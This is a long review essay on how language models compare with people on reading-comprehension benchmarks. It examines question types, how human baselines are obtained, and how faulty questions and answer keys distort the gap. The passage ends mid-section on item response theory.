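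Some plausible distractors are true according to the passage but do not answer the question. Others exaggerate, oversimplify or distort what the passage says. Questions with such distractors also needed prior knowledge more often. That correlation is partly built into the measure, because γᵢ rises whenever the correct option is worded differently from the passage, and such questions are hardly ever matching questions. The kind of knowledge needed is more informative. General world knowledge mattered most when the correct option had little in common with the passage, and linguistic knowledge when the correct option and the best distractor both closely resembled the passage, so that the reader had to notice a small difference in meaning.

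### The questions that every model missed

A year before C3, the same team (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2018) sorted the development questions in RACE into detail, inference, main idea, attitude and vocabulary. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's first GPT model with techniques modelled on how people study. "Highlighting" marks the words of the passage that also occur in the question or the option, and "self-assessment" trains the model on practice questions generated from the passages. The overall score rose from 58.7% to 63.2% with highlighting and to 60.4% with self-assessment, and both techniques helped on all five types of question.

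The researchers then examined the middle-school questions that all their models had missed and found that 82.0% needed world knowledge. For example, one passage mentions "Follow your heart" by an Australian writer, and the reader has to know that a work by a writer is probably a book. They also found that 19.7% of the missed questions required the reader to work out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to.

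The 82.0% figure doesn't by itself show that missing knowledge caused the failures, because questions that need knowledge seem to have been about as common in RACE generally. In the team's sample of RACE questions for the C3 paper, 85.3% needed prior knowledge. That category is close to what the team had earlier called "world knowledge", which they defined broadly enough to include paraphrase and negation. The comparison is imperfect because the C3 sample came from the whole test and not just the middle-school part.

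In *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018) gave one person 50 questions about film plots that all 11 of their convolutional networks (which detect short patterns of words) had answered incorrectly. She answered every one correctly. For 60% of the questions, she had to see that one statement follows from another, often by knowing what a word meant, for instance that characters with telekinetic abilities move objects with their minds. For 36% of them, she had to work out who a pronoun referred to.

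She reached 44% of her answers at least partly by eliminating options. One question was where the island of New Penzance lies, and the official answer was off the coast of North Carolina. The plot summary places the island in New England, but the other options were even less likely. This analysis has the same weakness as the RACE analysis: nobody counted how often the questions that the networks got right require the same skills.

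### Simple stories, wide gaps

The gap between models and people is not necessarily wide on hard texts. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, with 620 questions for each source. Crowd workers wrote half the questions without feedback. For the other half, workers tried each question on a model as they wrote and earned a bonus if the model failed. The model score is the average of eight fine-tuned models that had trained on RACE but not on the new questions.

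The table covers the questions where two other workers both agreed with the writer's answer. The human score is based on the majority vote of three further workers. The gaps are as published, so a few differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.

| Source of passages | People | Models | Gap | Gap without feedback | Gap with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, children's stories | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
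| RACE, school exams | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| ReClor, graduate admission tests | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Project Gutenberg, fiction | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 19.7 |
| Slate, magazine articles | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 19.1 |
| All sources | 93.1 | 78.2 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 21.5 |

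The gap averaged 14.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between sources. It was widest for children's stories, where people did best and the models did worst. Passage length was unrelated to the gap (a correlation of 0.01), and passages with longer words and sentences had very slightly smaller gaps (−0.08). Giving the workers feedback from a model more than doubled the gap, so the way they wrote the questions mattered more than the subject matter.

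The best model, DeBERTa xlarge, a larger relative of BERT, came closer to people than the average model did. It was 8.8 points behind people overall, but only 3.0 points behind on questions written without feedback. On those of these questions that were about Slate articles, it scored a point higher than people.

Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 of the questions by type. Questions about numbers, about places or the order of events, and about the logic of an argument were more common where the gap was at least 40 points than where it was 20 points or less. When the researchers measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type was significantly harder than the others, so these types were hard for the models in particular. Workers who saw the model fail may have learned that it gets "how many" questions wrong, which would have inflated the number of numerical questions, but the pattern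 also held when workers got no such feedback.

This probably explains much of the result for children's stories. A simple story has few facts to ask about, and workers tended to ask about quantities and the order of events instead. In one MCTest passage, Tony's parents call his friends' parents and invite them to a surprise party. The question is who invited whom, and the options differ only in how they combine Tony, his friends and the two sets of parents. The vocabulary is easy, but the reader has to keep track of everyone.

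On RACE, whether the gap is wider on middle-school or high-school questions depends on which human score is used. The best GPT system of 2018 trailed crowd workers by 13.1 points on middle-school questions and 4.9 points on high-school ones. It trailed the ceiling for human readers by 23.4 points on middle-school questions and 29.7 points on high-school ones.

### Tests of everyday knowledge

Two tests about everyday activities gave opposite results on whether common sense is harder for models than reading. *MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) contains short stories about activities such as planting a tree, with two answer options per question. A recurrent network scored 70.9% on questions whose answer was in the text and 75.2% on questions that required common sense. People scored 98.2% overall.

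A year later, the follow-up *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) found the usual order. The best model, a recurrent network called TriAN with access to a database of commonsense facts, scored 78% on text-based questions and 67% on those that need knowledge of everyday routines. People scored 97.4% overall. About half the questions needed such knowledge, so even if people made all their errors on these, they would have scored about 95% on them. The gap was therefore at least 28 points on these questions and at most 22 on text-based ones.

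The reversal came from how the researchers made the questions. For the first test, crowd workers saw only the name or a short description of an activity and wrote general questions about it. Many of these had the same answer whatever the story said. For example, the answer to where someone washed their hair is nearly always "in the shower", and a network can memorise that. For the second test, workers wrote questions about particular sentences, and the researchers then removed those sentences from the story. The researchers also chose the wrong answers that a simple classifier was least able to distinguish from the right ones. This choice of wrong answers accounted for about two thirds of TriAN's drop in accuracy between the tests, and the new way of collecting questions accounted for the rest.

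Questions beginning with "when" were the hardest for every model. In one, the reader has to choose whether someone put the nozzle in the tank before or after filling up with gas. The story no longer mentions the nozzle, so the reader has to know the usual order of events. Questions beginning with "how" were the easiest, since many were about numbers stated in the stories.

Of these tests, Cosmos QA relies most on common sense. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) found that 93.8% of a sample of its questions needed it, most often to infer causes and consequences (27.2%) or facts about a situation (23.8%). Their best model, built on BERT, scored 68.4% and people scored 94.0%, a gap of 25.6 points. In 2021, UNICORN reached 91.8%, 2.2 points below the same human score. The human score comes from 200 questions, so the remaining difference could be chance. By then, a model with enough pretraining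 and practice could nearly match people on a test of almost all commonsense questions.

People also find some types of question hard. QuAIL mixes questions with an answer in the text, questions that need world knowledge and questions that have no answer. In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (2020), Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues had two volunteers answer 180 of these questions and measured agreement with the official answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 on factual questions, 0.32 on questions about how long an event lasted and 0.25 on unanswerable questions. Without the world-knowledge questions, agreement on unanswerable ones rose to 0.83. Readers evidently found it hard to decide when a sensible guess was good enough. According to *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of such tests, models do not share this difficulty, so they may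 well do better than people on unanswerable questions.

### Breakdowns since 2025

Recent breakdowns suggest that the hardest question types have changed. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 2,103 multiple-choice questions covering 13 skills. The table shows six of the skills and four of the models. The distilled Llama is a small model that DeepSeek trained on the written-out reasoning of its larger model, R1, and o3-mini is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

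| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled Llama 8B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 59.0 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| World knowledge | 37.0 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Arithmetic | 34.5 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Several steps of inference | 37.0 | 57.4 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| Time | 43.0 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Passages that contradict known facts | 47.0 | 51.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |

Models were weak on numerical questions in 2022, but these were among o3-mini's best. It scored 51.5 points higher than the small Llama on arithmetic but 4.5 points lower on common sense. Compared with the small Llama, the distilled Llama of the same size scored 43 points higher on arithmetic and 16.5 points lower on common sense. Training on written-out reasoning seems to have helped with questions that have steps to work through, but not with everyday judgement.

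These scores cannot show that common sense has the widest gap, because Ma and colleagues did not test people. They also kept only questions that at least one of three small models had got wrong. The commonsense questions come from Cosmos QA, where the majority of human readers disagreed with the official answer on 6% of questions. Keeping questions that models miss will tend to raise the share of such disputed questions. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are considerably stronger.

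Prior knowledge can also lower scores. GPT-4o scored 12.0%, below chance, on questions about passages that contradict well-known facts, where the correct answer follows the passage. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Ma and colleagues think this is because larger models have memorised more facts and rely on them instead of the text.

Models have had trouble for longer with questions that require them to combine information. *SCOP* (2025), which tests five comprehension skills, found that language models still do better on questions about a small part of a document than on questions about the whole. Most of them also followed the logical links between sentences better in stories than in expository texts. Models can still fall far behind people on children's stories, because people find stories easier too.

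*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) compares models directly with people on separate reading skills. Human accuracy ranged from 81.7% on word recognition and decoding to 89.8% on reading efficiency, and GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the human participants on several subtests. The subtests are divided by reading skill rather than by kind of prior knowledge, so the results don't show whether common sense is still harder for models than for people.

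## Who are the human readers behind the human score?

Researchers use "human performance" to mean one reader's score, the average score of several readers, the score of a group's majority vote, an expert's score, or an estimate of the best score anyone could get. The choice can change the gap between models and humans a great deal, as it did on RACE.

### How three tests got their human scores

The human baseline on C3 comes from 300 hand-labelled test questions, half on written texts and half on dialogues. People got 93.3% of the first half right and 98.7% of the second, which works out to 12 mistakes in all. Sun and colleagues do not describe these readers, so the 96.0% could be one person's score or an average. The usual formula gives the sampling error of an accuracy p measured on n questions:

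SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.96 × 0.04/300) ≈ 0.011

That is 1.1 points, which puts the readers' true accuracy between about 93% and 98%. The error is negligible next to the 27.5-point gap of 2019, but not next to the 3-point lead that Huawei reported in 2025. It also accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Different readers might have scored quite differently. The questions come from exams for people learning Chinese, so a native speaker would presumably do much better than a foreign student.

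The lower of the two human scores on *RACE*, 73.3% overall, comes from crowd workers whom Lai and colleagues paid to answer 500 questions, with two workers per question. The workers earned $0.70 for a middle-school passage with five questions and $1.00 for a high-school one, and they also had to label the kind of reasoning each question required. Lai and colleagues could not be sure that every worker had been careful, so they also checked the questions by hand. The ceiling of 94.5% is the share of questions they found to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer.

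The 94.5% ceiling on RACE is the score someone would get by answering every valid question correctly and every faulty one wrongly. No reader earned it. Real readers would gain a little by guessing on the faulty questions and probably lose more through mistakes on the valid ones. A model that scored 84% would be 10.5 points below the ceiling and 10.7 points above the crowd workers.

The procedure for SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English tests that includes ReCoRD, is much better documented. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) hired crowd workers at an average of $23.75 an hour and gave them instructions and up to 30 practice questions, with official answers for checking their work. Only workers who completed at least five practice questions and scored at or above the median could move on to the real ones. Five workers then answered each question, and the majority's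 choice counted as the human answer. The sample was 100 questions for most of the tests that used this procedure.

The procedure follows one that Nangia and Bowman (2019) used in *Human vs. Muppet* for GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. They called their human score of 87.1 conservative because non-experts had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best model score was 83.9 when they wrote this in May 2019 and 88.4 by early July.

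A majority vote can be far more accurate than the people who cast it. If five readers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right on 94% of questions. The gain is smaller in practice because readers tend to get the same questions wrong. Still, a majority vote is a different measure from an average of individual scores, and SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 combines both. Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four of the eight tests from earlier papers. One of these tests is WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score of 80.0% is an average of individual annotators' scores.

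| Test | Readers | Questions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Not described | 300 | 96.0% |
| RACE | Crowd workers, two per question | 500 | 73.3% |
| RACE | None; share of valid questions | – | 94.5% |
| BoolQ (in SuperGLUE) | Majority of five trained crowd workers | 100 | 89.0% |
| RTE (in SuperGLUE) | Majority of five screened crowd workers | 500 | 93.6% |
| WiC (in SuperGLUE) | Average of four annotators | 100 each | 80.0% |

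Crowd workers' scores also depend on how well they understand the task. While choosing tests for SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues tried one in which the reader judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. BERT scored 91.9% and the crowd workers 84%. The researchers dropped the test and noted that their human baselines depended on how clear the instructions were and how engaged and able the workers were.

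### A novice and a medical expert

On a specialised text, the human score also depends on what the reader already knows. Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *CliCR*, built a fill-in-the-blank test from about 12,000 clinical case reports, each ending with a list of learning points. Each question leaves out a medical term from a learning point, and the reader has to restore it after reading the report. In one example, the missing word is "relapse", which doctors should avoid by reducing steroids gradually.

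Two people with a background in linguistics answered a sample of 100 questions, taking about 15 minutes for each. The one with medical training (the expert) had an F1 of 53.7, and the one without it (the novice) had 45.1. The best model, a recurrent network, scored 33.9 on the test set, 19.8 points below the expert and 11.2 below the novice. Using the novice as the standard instead of the expert therefore shrinks the gap by almost half.

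The expert's advantage was larger, about 10 points, on questions that required bridging inferences, which connect parts of a text through knowledge of the subject. Šuster and Daelemans explain this with Kintsch and Rawson's situation model, which a medical reader builds almost automatically, while a novice has to work out how the symptoms, drugs and test results are related. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With only one reader of each kind, the comparison can't separate the effect of medical training from other differences between the two people. By exact match, the expert got 35% of the questions right and the novice 31%, a difference of only four questions.

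Neither reader scored close to 100. Some learning points contain information that is not in the report, and about 16% of the sampled questions had no answer in it. Others had several acceptable answers. Faulty questions like these lower human scores on other tests too.

### The case against superhuman scores

By 2023, people ranked 8th on the leaderboard for SuperGLUE, 21st on the one for RACE and 30th on the one for SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that rankings like these did not justify claims of superhuman reading. On RACE, for example, the best system led people by almost 20 points, but that lead must be over the crowd workers, because a score 20 points above the ceiling would exceed 100%.

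The most basic objection to the comparison is that people and models answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the human score comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. That score has a sampling error of 3.1 points, and the five best models beat it by 1.5 to 3.4 points, so their leads could easily be due to chance.

Declerck and colleagues also criticise how test makers treated their readers. The people behind ReCoRD's human score earned about $3.60 an hour, which may be one reason models passed them so early. Chess programs, by contrast, had to beat Garry Kasparov before anyone called them superhuman. In the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers, who might have marked a slightly longer or shorter stretch of text. The score therefore probably understated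 how well people understood the text. Test makers often left out how many people took part, who they were and what training they got.

Most of these objections are sound, but not all of them suggest that the human score is too low. Declerck and colleagues list small samples among the factors that limit human performance, yet a random sample of 100 questions is as likely to raise the human score as to lower it. SuperGLUE's majority votes, and its rule that only the better half of the workers could continue, raised the human score above what an average reader would get. Whether this is unfair to the models depends on the claim. Researchers need the average score of ordinary readers to show that a model reads better than most people, but they need the scores of careful experts to show that it reads better than anyone.

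Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models read better than people, but they acknowledge that they could not claim people were still ahead without experiments under fair conditions. They recommend that test makers train and pay their human readers properly, describe them, and publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score.

### Standards since 2025

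*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a formal standard, has since set similar reporting requirements for AI developers who test models on chemistry and biology. For a human baseline, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

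Practice usually falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the participants. Reports on reading tests may be better or worse, but C3's description of its human readers would have failed the same audit.

The mismatch in sample size persists in *TASE* (2025), a test of fine-grained language tasks. Three native speakers each of Chinese, English and Korean answered 200 questions, while the models answered 1,000 per task. *TASE* defends the smaller sample with a statistical test that compares people's average on the 200 questions with the best models' scores on the full set. This cannot show that the sample is representative, which would require comparing the same model's scores on both sets.

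*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, has a more careful design. Its human participants were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, who were each paid $70 and advised to take regular breaks. They could use calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. With three groups, a reader can see which people a model matches.

### Short statements about who kissed whom

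A recent dispute shows how much these choices matter even for texts of a sentence or two. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short statements with common verbs and proper names. In one, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Such questions require no background facts and hardly any common sense, so they test whether there is a gap between models and people when readers need little more than the language itself.

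Dentella and colleagues tested 400 native speakers of English and seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's Bard. Each participant answered 20 of the questions three times. The models as a group did no better than chance. The best model, GPT-4, scored 83%, while people averaged about 90%. The researchers concluded that the models did not understand language as people do. They added that GPT-4 also fell short of the best human readers, the 51 who made no mistakes, but so did the other 349 people.

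Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* that the original study overestimated people and underestimated the models. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question together, as in the original study, and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, and scored 73.0%. Two of the original models, GPT-4 and Falcon, did better than the second group but not the first. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, got every item right.

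The 85.2% is the fairer comparison, because people who take an exam like C3 can look back at the passage, and the models could use the whole text. Rakshit and colleagues consider the 73.0% the better measure of human comprehension because people normally take in language once and in order. That may be true of conversation, but it is a poor standard for a reading test. Measured against the 85.2%, the models of 2023 did score below people, and the two reasoning models have since scored above them.

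Rakshit and colleagues attribute people's higher scores in the original study to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say Dentella and colleagues counted as test questions. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Even if they did count them, the checks would explain little of the difference, because they made up only 5% of the trials. Perfect answers on them would raise a score from 85.2% to 85.9%, still far from 90%. Practice from seeing every question three times might explain more, or the two groups of participants may have differed.

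The evidence that the original study underestimated the models is stronger. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people recheck the models' 840 free-form replies. A marking counted as an error if at least 80% of the reply's raters disagreed with it. They found that 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models. In one case, Falcon's "yes" had been marked wrong although the official answer was yes. When the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no", the correct answer was more probable on all 40 items, although only 66% of the model's written answers had been marked correct.

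Everyday knowledge could even lead to wrong answers. In 40% of the items, the question was about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, readers might naturally suppose that Alice kissed her back, but the official answer excludes that assumption. Human readers, Bard and Gemini all made more mistakes on these items.

Models improved quickly while the dispute went on. The first version of the reanalysis, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), placed human performance in the middle of the models' range. The title of the published version adds "or Better".

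Two members of the original team have since extended the test to 12 languages in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers adapted the items, and 40 people per language took the test, as did GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows six of the languages.

| Estimated accuracy (%) | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
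|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did significantly better than every model in every language, except that GPT-4o matched them in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. The human scores may be somewhat inflated. Moskvina and colleagues replaced 39 participants who had left answers out, failed attention checks or responded unusually fast or slowly. The percentages are also statistical estimates for a typical item, which tend to be higher than plain averages, so they are not directly comparable with the 85.2% in the reanalysis. Neither factor could explain the gap in Japanese, which was 39 points or more.

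The study did not include o1-mini or GPT-5, so it does not contradict the finding that reasoning models beat people in English. But it shows that a model can score far below people on questions that need almost no world knowledge. The same three models came within 4 points of people in Spanish, so their trouble in Greek and Japanese probably comes from the language rather than the statements' content.

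## How much of the gap comes from faulty questions and answer keys?

A reader who understands a passage will still lose points if the official answer is wrong. In early 2025, faulty questions and answer keys caused most of the errors that models made on three older English reading tests. They caused far fewer on a test of common sense, and they cannot explain why models trailed people by 27.5 points on C3 in 2019.

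### What makes a question faulty

A label error is a question whose official answer is wrong, or which has no single right answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of several kinds, the simplest being a wrong answer key. In DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, one passage says a battle ended on September 29 and three men were executed on October 10. The answer key gives the time between the two events as 12 days, but the right answer is 11.

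Other questions have no right answer. One problem in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, contradicts itself by beginning with ten cow stalls and ending with twenty. Another is ambiguous because it asks how many tomato vines Steve needs without making clear whether he is also growing tomatoes for his girlfriend.

The key to an open question may also omit valid answers. One question in HotpotQA, a test in which readers must combine two Wikipedia paragraphs, is about which actress a French performer dubs. The key lists only "Salma Hayek Pinault", so strict matching would reject "Salma Hayek".

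SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, to test whether models decline to reply. This design introduced faulty questions, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues traced this one to a sensible question in the original SQuAD. A worker had replaced "is" with "isn't", which produced a question that no passage could answer.

### An audit of fifteen older tests

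Vendrow and colleagues gave samples from fifteen tests to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys. On the reading tests, they also added valid answers that the keys had left out. They then compared how many errors 24 models made on the original and cleaned tests. When scoring the original tests, they had GPT-4o accept equivalent answers, such as "five" for "5", so that trivial differences would not count as errors.

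The table shows the three reading tests as well as GSM8K and the Winograd test, in which the reader must decide what a pronoun refers to, usually by using common sense. The last column gives the 24 models' average error rate on the questions that remained.

| Test | Questions sampled | Removed | Keys corrected | Share of errors due to faults | Error rate after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
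| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% | 6.0% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 1.9% |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 7.7% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the models averaged 56.2 errors before the cleaning and 9.9 after, a drop of 82%. On Winograd, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Winograd, which depends most on common sense, had the fewest faults of these five tests and the highest error rate after the cleaning.

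The format probably explains much of this contrast. Most of the faults in the reading tests came from questions so open that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. A Winograd question has two options, and experts wrote the test. C3's questions also have few options, at most four, and come from language exams, so the fault rates for SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA are a poor guide to it.

The range of 77% to 91% may also be too high. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faults in questions that models had got wrong, and removed any that seemed too ambiguous. If they sometimes mistook a hard question for a bad one, they removed a real model error too. Their judgement was reliable in mathematics, where their labels matched another team's on 99 of 100 questions, and they found that the other team had mislabelled the remaining one. But it is easier to agree on the answer to a maths problem than on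 whether a question about a passage is clear.

### What a perfect reader would score

Label errors put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect reader. Suppose that a share b of the questions is bad, that a share w has a wrong key, and that the reader happens to match the key on a share m of the bad ones. The reader's score is then

C = 1 − w − b(1 − m)

In the DROP sample, 41 of 250 questions were bad and another 6 had the wrong answer in the key, which leaves 203 sound ones. A perfect reader gets all 203 right and is marked wrong on the 6. If the reader matches the key on half the bad questions, it gains 20.5 points and scores 223.5 out of 250, or about 89%. The same calculation gives 84% for HotpotQA, 81% for SQuAD 2.0 and 99% for Winograd.

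The figure of one half is a guess, but the models' errors suggest it is reasonable. Cleaning SQuAD 2.0 eliminated about 46 errors per model. At most 4 of these can have come from the corrected keys, which leaves about 42 errors on the 86 removed questions, so the models matched the key on roughly half of them. On DROP they seem to have matched it on about 60%, which would raise the ceiling from 89% to 91%.

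A low ceiling doesn't necessarily produce a gap, because people lose points on faulty questions too. With a share f of faulty questions, the gap is

gap = (1 − f)(Hₛ − Mₛ) + f(H_f − M_f)

where H and M are the accuracy of people and of the model, on sound questions (s) and on faulty ones (f). If both match the faulty keys equally often, the second term is zero and the faults make the gap smaller. A lead of 20 points on the sound questions, for instance, shrinks to 18 points when a tenth of the test is faulty.

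Faulty questions and answer keys can widen the gap only if people match the faulty keys more often than models do, so they cannot explain the C3 result of 2019. People gave the official answer to 96.0% of the questions they tried, 27.5 points more than the model. For faults to account for that whole gap, people would have had to agree with a wrong or arbitrary key on more than a quarter of the test while the model disagreed with it.

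The human baseline works differently on RACE, where 94.5% is a ceiling that counts the invalid 5.5% of questions as wrong. The best model in NVIDIA's comparison missed 6.7% of the questions. If it missed every invalid question, those questions caused about 80% of its errors. If it matched the answer key on half of them, they caused about 40%.

### Errors that remained after the cleaning

Almost every model still failed some simple questions in the cleaned tests. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on HotpotQA or DROP, but it missed 5 questions on SQuAD 2.0 and 5 on Winograd. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors on Winograd, with 3.

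In one Winograd question, somebody who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, did not identify "it" as the coffee. The pen was already full of ink, so only the coffee could have got full of ink. The reader needs only everyday knowledge of what happens to ink in a hot drink.

Another failure had little to do with knowledge. A DROP question asks which of two events happened second, a Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but then gave the blockade as its answer. To see whether this error would recur, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 short historical passages and asked about each one twice, swapping the order of the two events. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small got more than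 85% of these questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many other models were wrong at least a quarter of the time.

Some of the remaining errors are less clear. One SQuAD 2.0 passage explains that builders have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, to avoid damaging them. The question is what digging a foundation prevents damage to. The official answer is that the passage gives no answer, because it is the marking that prevents damage. Twenty of the 24 models answered with the utility lines, and many people would probably do the same. Vendrow and colleagues did not give the cleaned tests to people, so their results don't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes than the models.

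The method can also miss faults, as they acknowledge, because nobody inspects a bad question if every model agrees with the key. The true number of faults is therefore higher than the table shows. This hardly affects the share of model errors due to faults, because a question that every model gets "right" adds no errors. But it could affect people's scores, since a person may read an ambiguous question differently from all the models.

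### When readers disagree about common sense

The answer key to a common-sense question can only be checked against what people generally think, and people don't always agree. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, separate this legitimate disagreement from careless labelling and unclear instructions. Their example is whether someone who ate a burrito also ate a sandwich. Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. In Natural Questions, a test built from search queries, 36% of annotators' short answers differed significantly from the majority's.

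Bowman and Dahl point out that disagreement can favour the model. A model trained on thousands of the test's questions can learn which answer annotators usually choose, while people rely on their own judgement. M_f is then larger than H_f in the formula for the gap, and the model may outscore people without understanding the texts any better. This would apply more to the fine-tuned models on Cosmos QA and C3 than to prompted ones.

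Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured how much people disagree on such questions. They collected several people's labels for each question in two tests, one in a laboratory and one through online workers. In the online test, the workers judged whether short statements such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. One of their measures is level noise, the spread between annotators' average labels:

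LN = SD(mean label of annotator 1, …, mean label of annotator n)

If three annotators call 70%, 60% and 50% of the statements plausible, the level noise is about 0.08. If their labels were identical, it would be zero. Kejriwal and colleagues found noise in both settings. The noise changed estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%.

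They also object to the usual reading of human scores. People score 90% or less on Social IQa, a test about social situations, and they find it odd to conclude that ordinary people are wrong about a tenth of social life when the answer key comes from other ordinary people. This is a good objection, though some of those readers will have been careless. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) describes similar problems in two multiple-choice tests. Some questions had several valid readings, some made no sense, and some had no good answer to choose.

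### Later audits and newer models

Several teams have since looked for label errors with the help of statistics that examiners use for human tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the ability θ of the test-taker and the difficulty z of the question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

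A language model that does well on the rest of a test should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. If results on one question have a low or negative correlation with results on the others, the question may be flawed. Truong and colleagues used this method on nine tests and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the worst test, 42 of the 50 were flawed. That rate doesn't apply to the whole test, because the reviewers checked only the questions most likely to be flawed.

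Some of these tests need more knowledge than the ones Vendrow and colleagues cleaned. In MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, the reviewers found questions that left out laboratory values or referred to missing images. Other questions had options so similar that doctors could argue for more than one. In a Thai exam, software had misread a seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. The nine tests also include OpenBookQA, which combines school science with common sense, but Truong and colleagues discuss no examples from it.

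Truong and colleagues' results for GSM8K confirm that Vendrow and colleagues had missed some faults. A reviewer found 16 more bad questions, although Truong and colleagues used a broader definition that includes faults in the scoring program. Of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had some fault, and 28 of those faults were in the scoring program, which sometimes accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", for example.

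The audit with the most recent models is Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which covers 114 models from 2023 to 2026. They extend the formula with a guessing level c, a ceiling d and a slope a, writing b for the difficulty:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

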